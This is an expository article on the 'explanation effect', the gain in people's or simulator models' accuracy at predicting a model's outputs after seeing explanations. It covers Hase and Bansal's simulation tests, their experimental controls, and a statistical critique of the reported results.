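# The explanation effect: measuring how much explanations improve people's predictions of a model

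## What is the explanation effect?

The explanation effect measures how much explanations of a machine learning model improve people's predictions of its outputs. Researchers ask people to predict some of the model's outputs, show them explanations, and ask them to predict again. The effect is people's accuracy after seeing the explanations minus their accuracy before. If a user correctly predicts 12 of 20 outputs before seeing explanations and 15 of 20 afterwards, her accuracy rises from 60% to 75%, and the explanation effect is 15 percentage points.

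Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, built the experiment behind the number, which their tables list simply as "Change". Novoa-Paradela, Fontenla-Romero and Guijarro-Berdiñas (2023), in *Explained anomaly detection in text reviews*, adapted the experiment to a filter for off-topic product reviews and wrote the measure as an equation:

Explanation effect = Post accuracy − Pre accuracy

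"Pre" and "Post" are simulation accuracies before and after the explanations. Simulation accuracy is the share of items on which a person's prediction matches the output of the task model, the model being explained. The effect can be zero, and it is negative when people predict worse after the explanations.

Researchers now use the same subtraction to judge the explanations that large language models give of themselves, as Hong and Roth (2026) do in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*. The predictor can now be a second language model, called the simulator, instead of a person, as in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) and *Would this change your answer?* (2026).

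### Models, outputs and explanations

Most of the early work concerns classifiers, which take an input and output one of a fixed set of classes. One of Hase and Bansal's two task models sorted sentences from movie reviews into positive and negative. The other took a row of facts about a person and output whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year. Both were neural networks, and a reader can learn almost nothing from a neural network's internal numbers about why it classified a given sentence as positive.

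An explanation, in this literature, is any text or picture meant to show a person how a model's output depends on its input. Several kinds recur:

- Feature weights score each part of the input for how far it pushed the output one way or the other. LIME, the method of Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, might mark a patient's sneezing and headache as evidence for the output "flu" and the lack of fatigue as evidence against it.
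- Rules state a condition under which the output almost always stays the same. In the method of Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, such a rule might be that a review containing both "not" and "bad" comes out as positive.
- Prototypes are known cases from the training data that the model represents as most similar to the new input.
- Decision-boundary explanations change an input a little at a time until the output flips.
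- Heatmaps colour the regions of an image that contributed most to the output.
- A language model's own account is text that it writes about its answer, either as step-by-step reasoning on the way there (a chain of thought) or as a justification on request afterwards.

Researchers often call this last kind a self-explanation, which can be confused with the "self-explanation effect" in the psychology of learning. That effect is the finding that students learn more when they explain what they are studying to themselves. *Eliciting Self-Explanations Improves Understanding* (Chi, de Leeuw and colleagues, 1994) extended the finding to new material.

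Feature weights and rules are usually local: they describe the model's behaviour around one input. LIME makes many altered copies of the input, records the model's output on each, and fits a simple weighted sum to the results, with the closest copies counting most. The weights may not hold for other inputs. In "this movie is not bad", the word "not" helps to make the output positive, and a reader who assumes it does the same in "not good" will predict the wrong output. An explanation can therefore be accurate for one input and still make people worse at predicting the model's output on others.

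### Simulatability

A model is simulatable to the extent that a person can predict its outputs on new inputs. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, used a stricter definition, under which a person should be able to take the input and the model's parameters and step through every calculation in reasonable time. Large neural networks fail that test. So do some models known for being easy to understand, since nobody can hold a very deep decision tree or an unwieldy list of rules in mind. Hase and Bansal drop the calculation requirement and check only whether the person's predictions are correct. This makes simulatability measurable for any model, but a correct prediction no longer guarantees that the person followed the model's calculations.

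Lipton gives a reason to measure this effect: the scores that developers optimise can miss what matters once a model is in use. He cites a model that estimated the risk of death from pneumonia and gave patients with asthma a lower risk than others. Asthmatic patients in the data did die less often, because hospitals had treated them more aggressively. But a hospital that used the model to decide who needed urgent care would have withdrawn the treatment that kept those patients alive. A standard accuracy score doesn't reveal this problem, since the model fits the records well. A doctor who could predict the model's output for an asthmatic patient would have had a chance to object.

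*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) argues more generally that some requirements cannot be fully formalized. For example, nobody can list every situation in which a complex system might fail, or every kind of discrimination to avoid. Explanations can help reveal these gaps, so researchers need a way to tell good explanations from bad ones. The most direct test is to have experts do the real task, such as doctors making diagnoses, but this is slow and expensive. Doshi-Velez and Kim therefore proposed simplified tasks that lay people can do and that are not tied to a particular application. Two of these tasks became the standard simulation tests.

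In forward simulation, a person sees a new input and predicts the task model's output on it. Doshi-Velez and Kim imagined showing the explanation together with that input. This makes the task trivial for many methods. A LIME explanation, for example, comes with the model's predicted probability. Hase and Bansal instead showed people explanations for one set of inputs and tested them on another, so people had to apply what they had learned to new inputs.

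In counterfactual simulation, a person sees an input and the model's output on it, then predicts the output on an altered version of the input. In Hong and Roth's example, the person sees a language model's answer to "Could a cheetah outrun a car?" and predicts its answer to "Could a cheetah outrun a sports car?", with or without the model's explanation of its first answer. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) uses the same setup. Doshi-Velez and Kim's version was harder because participants had to work out for themselves what change to the input would produce a desired output. Hase and Bansal turned this into a prediction task because prediction is easier to run at scale.

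Explanations that convey something general about the model help with forward simulation, while those that identify what mattered in a single case help with counterfactual simulation.

### Predicting the model and predicting the truth

In both tasks, the right answer is whatever the model outputs, even when the model is wrong. Suppose a model classifies four short movie reviews and gets two of them wrong. Ana reads the reviews carefully and answers with their true sentiment. Ben has noticed that the model outputs "positive" whenever a review contains the word "funny", and "negative" otherwise.

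| Review | True sentiment | Model's output | Ana's prediction | Ben's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm and funny. | positive | positive | positive | positive |
| A dull mess. | negative | negative | negative | negative |
| Tries to be funny and fails. | negative | positive | negative | positive |
| Moving from start to finish. | positive | negative | positive | negative |

Ana's predictions match the truth 100% of the time and the model's answers 50% of the time, while Ben's match the truth 50% of the time and the model's answers 100% of the time. Simulation accuracy counts only matches with the model's answers, and only Ben knows anything about this model.

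Ana's score depends heavily on how many of the items the model got right. Hase and Bansal's movie-review model was right on about 81% of its test reviews. On a random sample of those reviews, someone like Ana would match roughly 81% of the outputs without having learned anything about the model. Hase and Bansal therefore chose items so that correct and incorrect outputs were equally common.

Real participants do rely partly on the correct answer when they predict a model's output. Nguyen (2018), in *Comparing Automatic and Human Evaluation of Local Explanations for Text Classification*, asked crowdworkers to guess whether a classifier had assigned newsgroup posts to a Christianity group or an atheism group. When the highlighted words were ten chosen at random, which carry no real information about the classifier, workers matched its output on about 66% of the posts it had classified correctly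 and about 51% of those it had misclassified. Instructions only partly prevent this. Novoa-Paradela and colleagues warned their participants several times to imitate the model, and still suspected that some had used their own judgement. Hong and Roth called the language model a "robot" and told people to predict the robot's answer instead of giving their own.

### Simulation studies before 2020

People's accuracy with explanations means little unless we also know how accurate they were, or would have been, without them. In the study by Novoa-Paradela and colleagues, people matched 76.2% of the model's outputs before seeing explanations based on frequent words and 72.8% after, an effect of −3.4 points. The study's two other kinds of explanation had effects of −0.5 and 0.4 points. The task was easy to do from common sense, since the model only had to tell reviews of chocolate bars from reviews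 of other products.

Several earlier studies asked people to predict a model's output, and they differ mostly in what they compared the results with. In Nguyen's study, workers saw a text with some words highlighted and guessed the classifier's output on it. On movie reviews, they were right 87% of the time with highlights from the best method, which deletes each word in turn and records how far the classifier's confidence drops. With random highlights, they were right 52% of the time. The study didn't test predictions without highlights, and random highlights are a poor substitute for that test. The classifier was correct on about 62% of the movie reviews, so a worker who ignored the highlights and reported each review's true sentiment would have scored about 62%. The 35-point gap between the best and random highlights therefore probably overstates how much highlights improved predictions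 over reading the review alone.

*Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?* (Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues, 2018) included people who saw no explanations. The task model answered questions about images. Some of the 280 crowdworkers predicted whether it would answer correctly, and others predicted its exact answer. Each worker went through 50 practice items and 50 test items. The explanations were heatmaps of the image, maps of the words and regions to which the model gave most weight, or bar charts of its confidence. None of them made a statistically significant difference to accuracy, but practice with immediate feedback raised it by about 13 points for predicting whether the model would be right, and from 21% to 51% for predicting its exact answers. The study compared different groups of people, so there is no Pre accuracy for any individual. Workers without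 feedback correctly predicted whether the model would be right only 62.7% of the time, when always guessing "correct" would have scored 58.3%.

*An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) instead measured which features of a set of rules make it hard to use. Participants used hand-written rules to work out which food or medicine a system would recommend to an imaginary alien. The rules stayed in view and contained everything needed for the answer. A score without them would have been meaningless, since nobody knows an alien's tastes. Newly defined concepts made the rules harder to use than repeated terms did.

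The *Anchors* study is the closest to the later experiment. For its two tabular datasets, 26 students with some training in machine learning browsed ten of the model's predictions and then predicted its output on ten new cases. They predicted ten more after seeing one explanation, and another ten after seeing two. Hase and Bansal write that no earlier evaluation had a baseline in which users saw the same examples without explanations. That may be strictly true of *Anchors*, although its users did make their first predictions before seeing any explanations. The claim is harder to reconcile with Chandrasekaran and colleagues' study, which compared a group that saw explanations only during practice with a group that practised without them.

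What keeps the *Anchors* figures from giving an explanation effect is the scoring. Ribeiro and colleagues told users to predict only when very confident and otherwise to choose "I don't know". They then reported precision, the share of attempted predictions that were right, separately from coverage, the share of cases that users attempted. On the income data the results were:

| | Precision | Coverage | Right, as a share of all cases |
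|---|---|---|---|
| Before explanations | 54.8% | 79.6% | about 44% |
| After one anchor rule | 100.0% | 43.1% | about 43% |
| After one LIME explanation | 68.3% | 89.2% | about 61% |

The last column is precision multiplied by coverage, which gives the share of all cases that users predicted correctly. Users had much higher precision with anchor rules than with LIME, but the rules did not increase the number of cases they got right, and LIME did better on that measure. Both comparisons are fair as far as they go, since users did learn from the rules when to hold back, which has some value. However, neither column measures simulation accuracy, because we don't know how users would have done on the cases they skipped. Hase and Bansal solved this problem by requiring a prediction on every item.

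## How is the effect measured, step by step?

Hase and Bansal ran two tests, one for forward simulation and one for counterfactual simulation. Before testing, each participant took a short lesson on the task and the kind of explanation they would see, then a quiz.

### The forward test

The forward test has four phases:

1. The participant studies 16 examples. Each consists of an input, its true label and the task model's output, with no explanation.
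2. She predicts the task model's output on new inputs, either 16 or 32 of them depending on how much time she has. Her score is the Pre accuracy.
3. She goes back to the same 16 examples, which now come with explanations. She reads them at her own pace and rates from 1 to 7 how well each one shows "why the system thought what it did".
4. She predicts the outputs on the inputs from phase 2 again. Her score is the Post accuracy.

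She can't look at the examples while she is predicting, so the explanations help only if she takes something general from them and remembers it. If several explanations give "funny" a large positive weight, for instance, she can predict "positive" for a new review that contains the word, even if the review is scathing. Some participants said they found it hard to remember what they had learned.

Novoa-Paradela and colleagues kept the four phases but used 20 examples and only 10 test reviews. One changed prediction can therefore move a participant's accuracy by 10 percentage points, compared with about 6 points on 16 items and 3 on 32.

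### The counterfactual test

The counterfactual test has no separate examples to study. In the first round, the participant sees 32 inputs (or 16 if time is short), each with its true label, the model's output and an altered version of the input. She predicts the model's output on the altered version. In the second round, she sees all of this again, plus an explanation of the model's output on the original input. She can see the explanation while she predicts, so she doesn't have to remember it.

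One of the test items is a review that begins "a cynical and serious look at teenage boys". The review is positive, but the model classified it as negative. In the altered version, "crass and deliberate" replaces "cynical and serious". In the LIME explanation of the original output, a baseline of 0.54 plus the weights of five words gives 0.41, on a scale where higher numbers mean more positive. The largest weight in magnitude is −0.18, for "cynical".

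A participant could reason that the total would be 0.59 without "cynical", which would probably make the output positive. But "crass" might lower the total just as much. The explanation has no weight for "crass" because the word wasn't in the original, so she still has to work out how the model is likely to treat it.

Hase and Bansal generated the altered inputs automatically. For each original, they sampled 10,000 small variations, then randomly picked one that gave the output they needed, either the same as the original's or the opposite. In the income data, a variation changed one to three facts about the person to other random values. In the reviews, it replaced up to five words with words that a standard language resource lists as similar.

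Some of the resulting sentences are strange, such as one about a film that is "vibrant with devoid events". Hase and Bansal acknowledge that no real review would read like this, but they wanted to assess how the model behaves on any input. That's a reasonable aim, but it means the counterfactual results for text partly concern sentences the model's users would rarely meet.

### The formula for one person and for a group

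For one participant, the calculation is:

Explanation effect = 100 × (items right in the second round − items right in the first round) ÷ number of items

For a group, researchers can average the participants' individual effects, or they can pool all the items and apply the formula once. The two methods give the same result if everyone answers the same number of items, but they can differ otherwise. Suppose that with explanations, one participant gets 4 more items right out of 32, and another gets 2 fewer right out of 16. Their individual effects are 12.5 and −12.5 points, which average to zero. Pooled, they got 2 more items right out of 48, an effect of about 4.2 points.

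Some of Hase and Bansal's participants left before finishing, so the analysis includes only items that a participant answered in both rounds. Without this rule, someone who left before reaching the hardest items in the second round could seem to have improved.

### Gains and losses

The same effect can come from very different changes in people's predictions. Call an item a gain if the participant got it wrong in the first round and right in the second, and a loss if the opposite happened. Items that she got right both times add equally to both accuracies, so they cancel out when we subtract. That leaves:

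Explanation effect = 100 × (gains − losses) ÷ number of items

Here is a participant who predicts 20 items:

| | Right in the second round | Wrong in the second round |
|---|---|---|
| Right in the first round | 7 | 5 |
| Wrong in the first round | 5 | 3 |

She got 12 items right in each round, so her accuracy was 60% both times and the effect is zero. Yet she changed half of her predictions, five from wrong to right and five from right to wrong. A participant who ignored the explanations and gave the same answers in both rounds would also have an effect of zero.

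Counting gains and losses shows how much people's predictions changed but not why, so we can't conclude from this participant's counts that the explanations helped her with five items and misled her on five others. Someone who guessed at random between two options in both rounds would also have five gains and five losses on average.

Positive effects have the same ambiguity. A rise from 12 to 15 correct predictions out of 20 could consist of three gains and no losses, or of eight gains and five losses. If the losses are real, an explanation with the second pattern is riskier to use, because it leads people to abandon correct predictions. Hong and Roth give an example in which an explanation compared mail carriers to people with more dangerous jobs, and a participant took this to mean that the model would judge police officers to be in danger. They class this as a case where a plausible detail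 draws people away from a correct prediction.

*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* includes counts of gains and losses for a language model that predicted another model's answers to 1,204 questions. These are the results for three kinds of explanation of Llama-3's answers:

| Explanation | Gains | Losses | No change | Effect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The single most important word | 58 | 62 | 1,084 | −0.3 |
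| Important passages, rewritten as a fluent sentence | 57 | 37 | 1,110 | +1.7 |
| Chain of thought | 332 | 43 | 829 | +24.0 |

Single words and rewritten sentences produced almost the same number of gains. The rewritten sentences had a higher effect only because they produced fewer losses. Although the effect of single words was near zero, the simulator's prediction went from wrong to right or from right to wrong on 120 items. Some of these changes may have little to do with the explanation's content, since any addition to a prompt can change an uncertain prediction.

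"No change" in this table means that the prediction stayed right or stayed wrong. The answers were free text, so the simulator could switch from one wrong answer to another without changing the effect or the counts. This can't happen with only two possible outputs, because every changed prediction is then a gain or a loss.

### Keeping explained items apart from test items

Hase and Bansal say their tests are the first to combine four controls: they separate explained items from test items, balance the model's correct and incorrect outputs, require people to answer every item, and compare the results with a baseline in which people see examples without explanations.

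People predict the model's output on different reviews from the ones explained to them, so they can't read the answer off an explanation. If a LIME explanation came with the review whose output they had to predict, their accuracy would approach 100%. The effect would then be large for any explanation that includes the model's score.

According to Hase and Bansal, people in three earlier studies saw explanations for the same items on which they had to predict the model's output. One of these studies was by Chandrasekaran and colleagues. As a partial precaution, they used bar charts that showed the model's confidence in its five most likely answers without naming them.

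In the forward test, participants see explanations for one set of inputs and are tested on an entirely different set. In the counterfactual test, each test input is an altered version of an explained one. An explanation may well reveal the model's output on the original input, but this gives participants no new advantage in the second round because they already saw that output in the first.

### Balancing correct and incorrect outputs

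Hase and Bansal used equal numbers of correct "positive", incorrect "positive", correct "negative" and incorrect "negative" outputs, so that nobody could succeed just by giving the true label. A set of 32 has eight of each.

Someone who always gives the true label predicts the model's output correctly on the 16 items where the model is right and incorrectly on the other 16, and so scores 50%. Always answering "positive" also scores 50%, because half of the model's outputs are positive. Hase and Bansal describe this control in their slides as balance "by model correctness and model output".

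A participant who always guessed the true label would correctly predict about 83% of a random sample of the income model's outputs, because the model was right that often. Explanations could then raise that participant's score by at most 17 percentage points.

Unbalanced data can also produce an effect when people have learned nothing about the model. Suppose a participant simply gives her own judgement of the true label. Let *t* be the share of labels she judges correctly and *p* the share of items on which the model is right. If she judges equally well whether the model is right or wrong, and there are only two labels, then:

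Simulation accuracy = *p* × *t* + (1 − *p*) × (1 − *t*)

The first part covers items where she and the model are both right, and the second covers items where both are wrong.

| Labels she judges correctly | Her accuracy if the model is right on 50% of items | Her accuracy if the model is right on 83% of items |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 50% | 63% |
| 90% | 50% | 76% |
| 100% | 50% | 83% |

An explanation that highlights revealing words might help her judge the reviews themselves and raise *t* from 70% to 90%. This would appear as an explanation effect of 13 points on the unbalanced items, although she has learned nothing about when the model goes wrong. On balanced items, the effect would be zero.

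A study should balance correct and incorrect outputs as well as classes. Novoa-Paradela and colleagues used equal numbers of normal and off-topic reviews, but they don't report balancing correct and incorrect outputs. This may be one reason their participants already matched 70% to 76% of the outputs before seeing any explanations.

The counterfactual test also needs a balance between inputs that change the output and inputs that don't, because people can always predict that the output will stay the same. Hase and Bansal chose the altered inputs so that the output changed half of the time, which gives this strategy a score of 50%. In Hong and Roth's study, people's accuracy without explanations was 82% when the follow-up question only strengthened or weakened a word such as "all" or "some", but 36% when it reversed an assumption behind the original question. They found that when the two questions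 were similar, many participants predicted the same answer as before, which was often correct.

When there are many possible outputs, a model may favour a few of them. In Chandrasekaran and colleagues' study, always giving the model's most common answer to each question would have scored 31%, about ten percentage points more than workers scored without feedback. Part of the workers' improvement with practice may therefore have come from learning which answers were common. They could learn this about the model without understanding how it uses the image.

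Because of balancing, half of the outputs in Hase and Bansal's tests were errors, compared with about one in six for the income model in general. The accuracies therefore don't estimate how well people would predict the model in ordinary use. Participants also knew about the balancing, since the screening quiz checked that they understood it, so they had more reason than an ordinary user to look for errors.

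### Forcing an answer

If people may skip items, explanations that apply to very few inputs have an advantage, as anchor rules did when users could answer "I don't know". Participants in Hase and Bansal's study and in Hong and Roth's had to predict every item. Hong and Roth's participants had to choose "yes" or "no" even if they had no idea, but they could show they were guessing by choosing the lowest confidence rating.

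Hase and Bansal's slides mention penalising skipped items as an alternative. This prevents people from benefiting when they skip, but it can create a different distortion, which is visible in Hong and Roth's results for language models. There, GPT-3.5 predicted GPT-4's answers and could decline to guess, which counted as a wrong prediction. These are its results on questions with added background facts, where the explanations were chains of thought:

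| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Questions attempted | 67.4% | 94.8% |
| Right, as a share of attempted questions | 89.4% | 86.3% |
| Right, as a share of all questions | 60.3% | 81.8% |

The effect on all questions is 21.5 points, but the whole increase came from the simulator attempting more questions. Its accuracy on the questions it attempted fell slightly. If we replace each skipped question with a coin flip, the accuracies become about 77% and 84%, and the effect shrinks to about 8 points. Requiring an answer to every question avoids most of this problem because people already guess some answers correctly in the first round.

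### A baseline of unexplained examples

People can learn a lot about a model just from seeing its outputs. Suppose people who know nothing about a model predict 50% of its outputs correctly, people who have studied 16 plain examples predict 62%, and people who have studied the same examples with explanations predict 66%. Comparing only the first and last groups would suggest that the explanations added 16 points, when they added 4. In Chandrasekaran and colleagues' study, practice raised accuracy and explanations made no significant difference, so the same comparison would have made the explanations look effective.

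This is why the forward test begins with examples that have no explanations. The first round of the counterfactual test serves the same purpose. Participants see the same inputs, labels and outputs as in the second round, but without the explanations.

Each person's two scores also come from the same items, so a difference between them can't be due to one set being harder. All participants who worked on a dataset saw the same items, so no explanation method was tested on an easier set than another. Hase and Bansal conclude that any improvement in the second round of the forward test is "attributable only to the addition of explanations", and Novoa-Paradela and colleagues repeat the claim for their own version. The claim holds only if people would have done no better on a second attempt without explanations, which neither study tested.

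## What did the first full study find, and how certain are its numbers?

Hase and Bansal reported 20 explanation effects, of which only two were statistically significant. With LIME explanations, accuracy on the income data rose by 11.25 percentage points. With prototype explanations, accuracy in the counterfactual test rose by 9.53 points. Both results are uncertain, and the other 18 don't show that explanations failed. Such studies are still rare. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025) reported that only 0.7% of papers on explainable AI tested their claims on people.

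### Participants and data

Hase and Bansal recruited 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. They rejected two who did badly on the screening quiz and one who finished implausibly fast. Ten of the remaining 29 took part again with a new dataset and a new kind of explanation, for a total of 39 user tests.

The study had ten conditions, one for each combination of dataset and explanation method. The five methods were LIME, anchor rules, prototypes, decision-boundary explanations and a composite of the other four. Each condition had at least three complete tests, and the remaining participants were assigned to the composite.

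The forward test produced 1,103 responses and the counterfactual test 1,063, for a total of 2,166. Each person could contribute at most 64, so as few as three people could have given the 179 responses for LIME on the income data. For comparison, the plan for *Explanation Navigator* (2026), an online study of how people interpret explanations, required about 53 participants per condition.

The prototype condition also apparently used a different model from the other conditions, though one with similar accuracy. LIME, anchor rules and decision-boundary explanations can describe any model, but prototype explanations come from a neural network that does the classifying itself. Comparing prototypes with LIME therefore partly means comparing two models.

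### The two results tables

Hase and Bansal first sorted the responses by dataset. The table below gives each effect in percentage points, with the half-width of its 95% confidence interval after the ± sign. The p-value is the probability of an estimate at least this far from zero if the true effect were zero. Estimates with a p-value below .05 count as significant.

| Explanations | Movie reviews | p | Income data | p |
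|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.99 ± 9.58 | .834 | **11.25 ± 8.83** | **.014** |
| Anchor rules | 1.71 ± 9.43 | .704 | 5.01 ± 8.58 | .234 |
| Prototypes | 3.68 ± 9.67 | .421 | 1.68 ± 10.07 | .711 |
| Decision boundary | −1.93 ± 13.25 | .756 | 5.27 ± 10.08 | .271 |
| Composite | 3.80 ± 11.09 | .486 | 0.33 ± 10.30 | .952 |
| *Pre accuracy, all participants* | *62.67%* | | *70.74%* | |

They then sorted the same responses by type of test:

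| Explanations | Forward test | p | Counterfactual test | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 5.70 ± 9.05 | .197 | 5.25 ± 10.59 | .309 |
| Anchor rules | 0.86 ± 10.48 | .869 | 5.66 ± 7.91 | .140 |
| Prototypes | −2.64 ± 9.59 | .566 | **9.53 ± 8.55** | **.032** |
| Decision boundary | −0.92 ± 11.87 | .876 | 2.48 ± 11.62 | .667 |
| Composite | −2.07 ± 8.51 | .618 | 7.36 ± 9.38 | .122 |
| *Pre accuracy, all participants* | *69.71%* | | *63.13%* | |

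Nobody had seen an explanation in the first round, so differences between the groups' Pre accuracies were mostly chance. Hase and Bansal estimated each group's Pre accuracy with a random effects model, which pulls a small group's average toward the average of all participants. If a group of three people averages 62% and the overall average is 71%, the model's estimate for that group falls between the two. This makes the estimates less noisy and gives some protection against regression to the mean.

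Hase and Bansal's slides show accuracy with LIME on the income data rising from 70.74% to 81.99%. The first number is the average for all participants who worked on the income data, whatever explanations they later saw, and the second is that average plus 11.25 percentage points.

Each table also combines results that readers might want to see separately. Hase and Bansal write that LIME improved both forward and counterfactual simulation on the income data, but the 11.25 points are an average over the two tests, so one test could account for most of the gain. Likewise, the 9.53 points for prototypes are an average over the two datasets.

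Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022) confused some of these numbers in *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, where they trained machine learning models to stand in for participants and checked them against the 2020 results. They list 81.9% ± 8.8 as people's accuracy with LIME in forward simulation, but the 81.9% also includes the counterfactual test, and the 8.8 is the uncertainty of the change in accuracy, not of the accuracy itself. In forward simulation alone, the effect of LIME was 5.70 points and not significant.

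Across the methods in the second table, the average effect, weighted by number of responses, is about −0.1 points in the forward test and about 6 points in the counterfactual test. Hase and Bansal suggest that prototype explanations may help only when people can see them next to the input. The same could be true of most of the other methods, although the tables have no confidence interval for these averages.

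One item from the counterfactual test illustrates how an explanation can help. The model classified the review "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two" as positive, and the output stayed positive when "bothers" replaced "sucks". Three of six predictions were right before people saw LIME or prototype explanations, and five of six were right afterwards. LIME gave positive weights to "funny" and "moment", which were still in the altered review, so a reader had good reason to expect the same output.

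The other item replaced "bittersweet" with "teary" and made two other changes, and the output flipped to negative. Only 7 of 13 predictions were right with explanations. The anchor rule consisted of the word "bittersweet", so it didn't apply to the new version. LIME's weights for the changed words were too small to suggest they mattered.

### Resampling people and items

Hase and Bansal calculated their confidence intervals with a bootstrap, which estimates how much a result would vary if researchers repeated the study. A computer draws a new sample from the existing data with replacement, so some data points appear several times and others not at all. It recalculates the effect from that sample and repeats the process many times. The spread of the recalculated effects indicates the uncertainty.

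The simplest version would draw individual responses, treating each of the 179 responses for LIME as if it came from a different person judging a different item. But one person's responses tend to resemble each other, and so do different people's responses to the same item. For example, if a participant misunderstands LIME, this affects all of her predictions.

Hase and Bansal therefore used a block bootstrap that draws participants and items separately. *Regression Analysis of Proportion Outcomes with Random Effects* (2018) gives an example: if the computer draws a participant twice and an item three times, that participant's response to that item appears six times in the new sample.

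Owen (2007), in *The pigeonhole bootstrap*, worked out how much difference this makes. When every person answers every item, his formula for the variance of an average reduces to:

Variance = (variance between people ÷ number of people) + (variance between items ÷ number of items) + (remaining variance ÷ number of responses)

The simple bootstrap in effect divides all three kinds of variance by the number of responses. If three people answer 64 items each, and the true effect varies between people with a standard deviation of 8 points, this variation alone gives the average effect a standard error of 8 ÷ √3, or about 4.6 points. With the simple bootstrap, its estimated contribution would be 8 ÷ √192, or about 0.6 points.

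People seem to differ a lot in how well they use explanations. When Chen and colleagues later ran their own experiment with 20 people per condition, scores varied more with LIME than with other explanations. They believe this is because many participants, but not all, learned how to use LIME. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), only some participants reached high accuracy in a forward simulation task, even when the explanations were fully correct. In a group of three to five people, the result depends heavily on how many of them happen to use explanations well.

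Resampling both people and items was the right choice, but it isn't exact with so few people. Owen shows that the method overstates the variance, which makes intervals too wide, and that the error is small only if each item has many responses. But Hesterberg (2014), in *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap*, shows that common bootstrap intervals are too narrow in small samples. With five independent observations, an interval that should miss the true value 2.5% of the time on each side misses it 7.7% of the time on each side. By the same calculation, the figure for three observations is about 12.5%. We can't tell from the published figures which error is larger, so the intervals are best read as approximate.

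### Twenty tests on the same responses

Even if no explanation had any effect, each test would have a 5% chance of a significant result. With ten independent tests, the chance of at least one significant result would be 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. The lowest of the ten p-values would have about a 13% chance of being .014 (the value for LIME) or less, and about a 28% chance of being .032 (the value for prototypes) or less.

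The Bonferroni correction deals with this by dividing the significance threshold by the number of tests. For the ten tests in one table, the threshold becomes .005, and neither finding meets it. Counting only the five tests in each finding's own column raises the threshold to .01, but neither finding meets that either.

The Bonferroni correction is strict. It limits the chance of even one false positive, so it misses more real effects. Hase and Bansal set out to compare five methods and drew attention to the results that reached significance, which makes a correction relevant here. Someone who had decided in advance to look only at LIME on income data could reasonably take the .014 at face value. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a guide to reporting evaluations of AI, recommends that researchers explain how they handled multiple comparisons and which effects they could have detected.

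Both tables contain the same 2,166 responses, so the second isn't an independent test of the first. The prototype method's average effect across all its responses was about 3 points, whichever table we calculate it from. The 9.53-point figure leaves out the forward test, where the estimate was negative. LIME's overall average is between 5 and 6 points. There may be good reasons why prototypes would help in one test and not the other, but dividing the same data a second way also makes it more likely that some result will be significant by chance.

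### How large an effect could the study detect?

The 95% interval for LIME on income data has a half-width of 8.83 points, or about 1.96 standard errors, so the standard error is about 4.5 points. Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, note that a true effect must be 2.8 standard errors from zero for a study to have an 80% chance of detecting it. For LIME on income data, that is 12.6 points. Across all 20 estimates, it ranges from about 11 to 19 points.

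Smaller effects can still come out as significant, but only when chance inflates them. An estimate with this standard error has to reach about 8.8 points to be significant. If the true effect is 5 points, the only significant estimates in the right direction are those that overshoot it by almost 4 points or more. The next table applies Gelman and Carlin's method to a standard error of 4.5 points, assuming that the estimates follow a normal distribution around the true effect:

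| True effect (points) | Chance of a significant result | Average size of significant estimates (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7% | 10.7 |
| 5 | 20% | 11.3 |
| 10 | 60% | 12.9 |
| 12.6 | 80% | 14.2 |

A true effect of 5 points would thus produce significant estimates that average 11.3 points, almost exactly the 11.25 that Hase and Bansal found for LIME. Their estimate is also compatible with a true effect of 10 or 15 points, and the table shows that it does little to distinguish between these possibilities.

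Gelman and Carlin apply the method to a study in which the most attractive parents were 8 percentage points more likely than others to have a daughter as their first child, with a p-value of .015. Earlier research on births suggested that any real difference would be well under 1 point. Even if the difference were a full point, statistically significant results from a study of that size would overstate its size about eightfold on average, and 19% of them would have the wrong sign.

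The numbers are similar to those for LIME, but the background knowledge is very different, because nobody has shown that explanation effects must be tiny. Novoa-Paradela and colleagues found no real benefit, but they used an easy task and other kinds of explanation. We therefore can't say whether, or by how much, LIME's 11.25 points exaggerate the true effect.

The exaggeration arises when readers pick out the two significant estimates and treat them as the size of the benefit. Hase and Bansal published all 20 estimates, so there is no reason to think that this kind of selection inflated the whole set.

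*Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors* questions the usefulness of such calculations and argues for alternatives such as the critical effect size, the smallest estimate that would have been significant. Here it is about 8.8 points, which leads to much the same caution, because even if LIME had a modest benefit, an estimate of that size could not have been significant in this study.

The 18 results that weren't significant are just as imprecise. All of their confidence intervals include zero, but 16 also include a gain of 10 points. For composite explanations on movie reviews, the interval runs from about −7 to 15. These results don't show that the explanations fail to help, and Hase and Bansal warn that some methods may improve simulatability even though the study didn't measure it precisely enough to detect this. The strongest evidence against a large gain comes from the forward test, where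 the intervals for prototypes and composite explanations end at about 7 and 6 points.

Small studies were normal in the field at the time. Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, examined experiments in which people rated the output of language systems. The most common design, with three raters and 100 items, could reliably detect only large differences. Peters and Carman (2023), in *Unjustified Sample Sizes and Generalizations in Explainable AI Research*, reviewed 220 user studies of explanations from 2012 to 2022 and found that most gave no rationale for their sample size.

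### Is LIME better than the other methods?

On the income data, LIME had a significant effect and anchor rules did not, but the published figures give no good evidence that LIME beat anchor rules. The difference between the two effects is 11.25 − 5.01 = 6.24 points. If we treat the estimates as independent, the standard error of the difference is √(4.5² + 4.4²), or about 6.3 points, which gives a 95% interval from about −6 to 19 and a p-value of about .32. A direct comparison of the groups' responses might be somewhat more precise, because the groups answered the same items.

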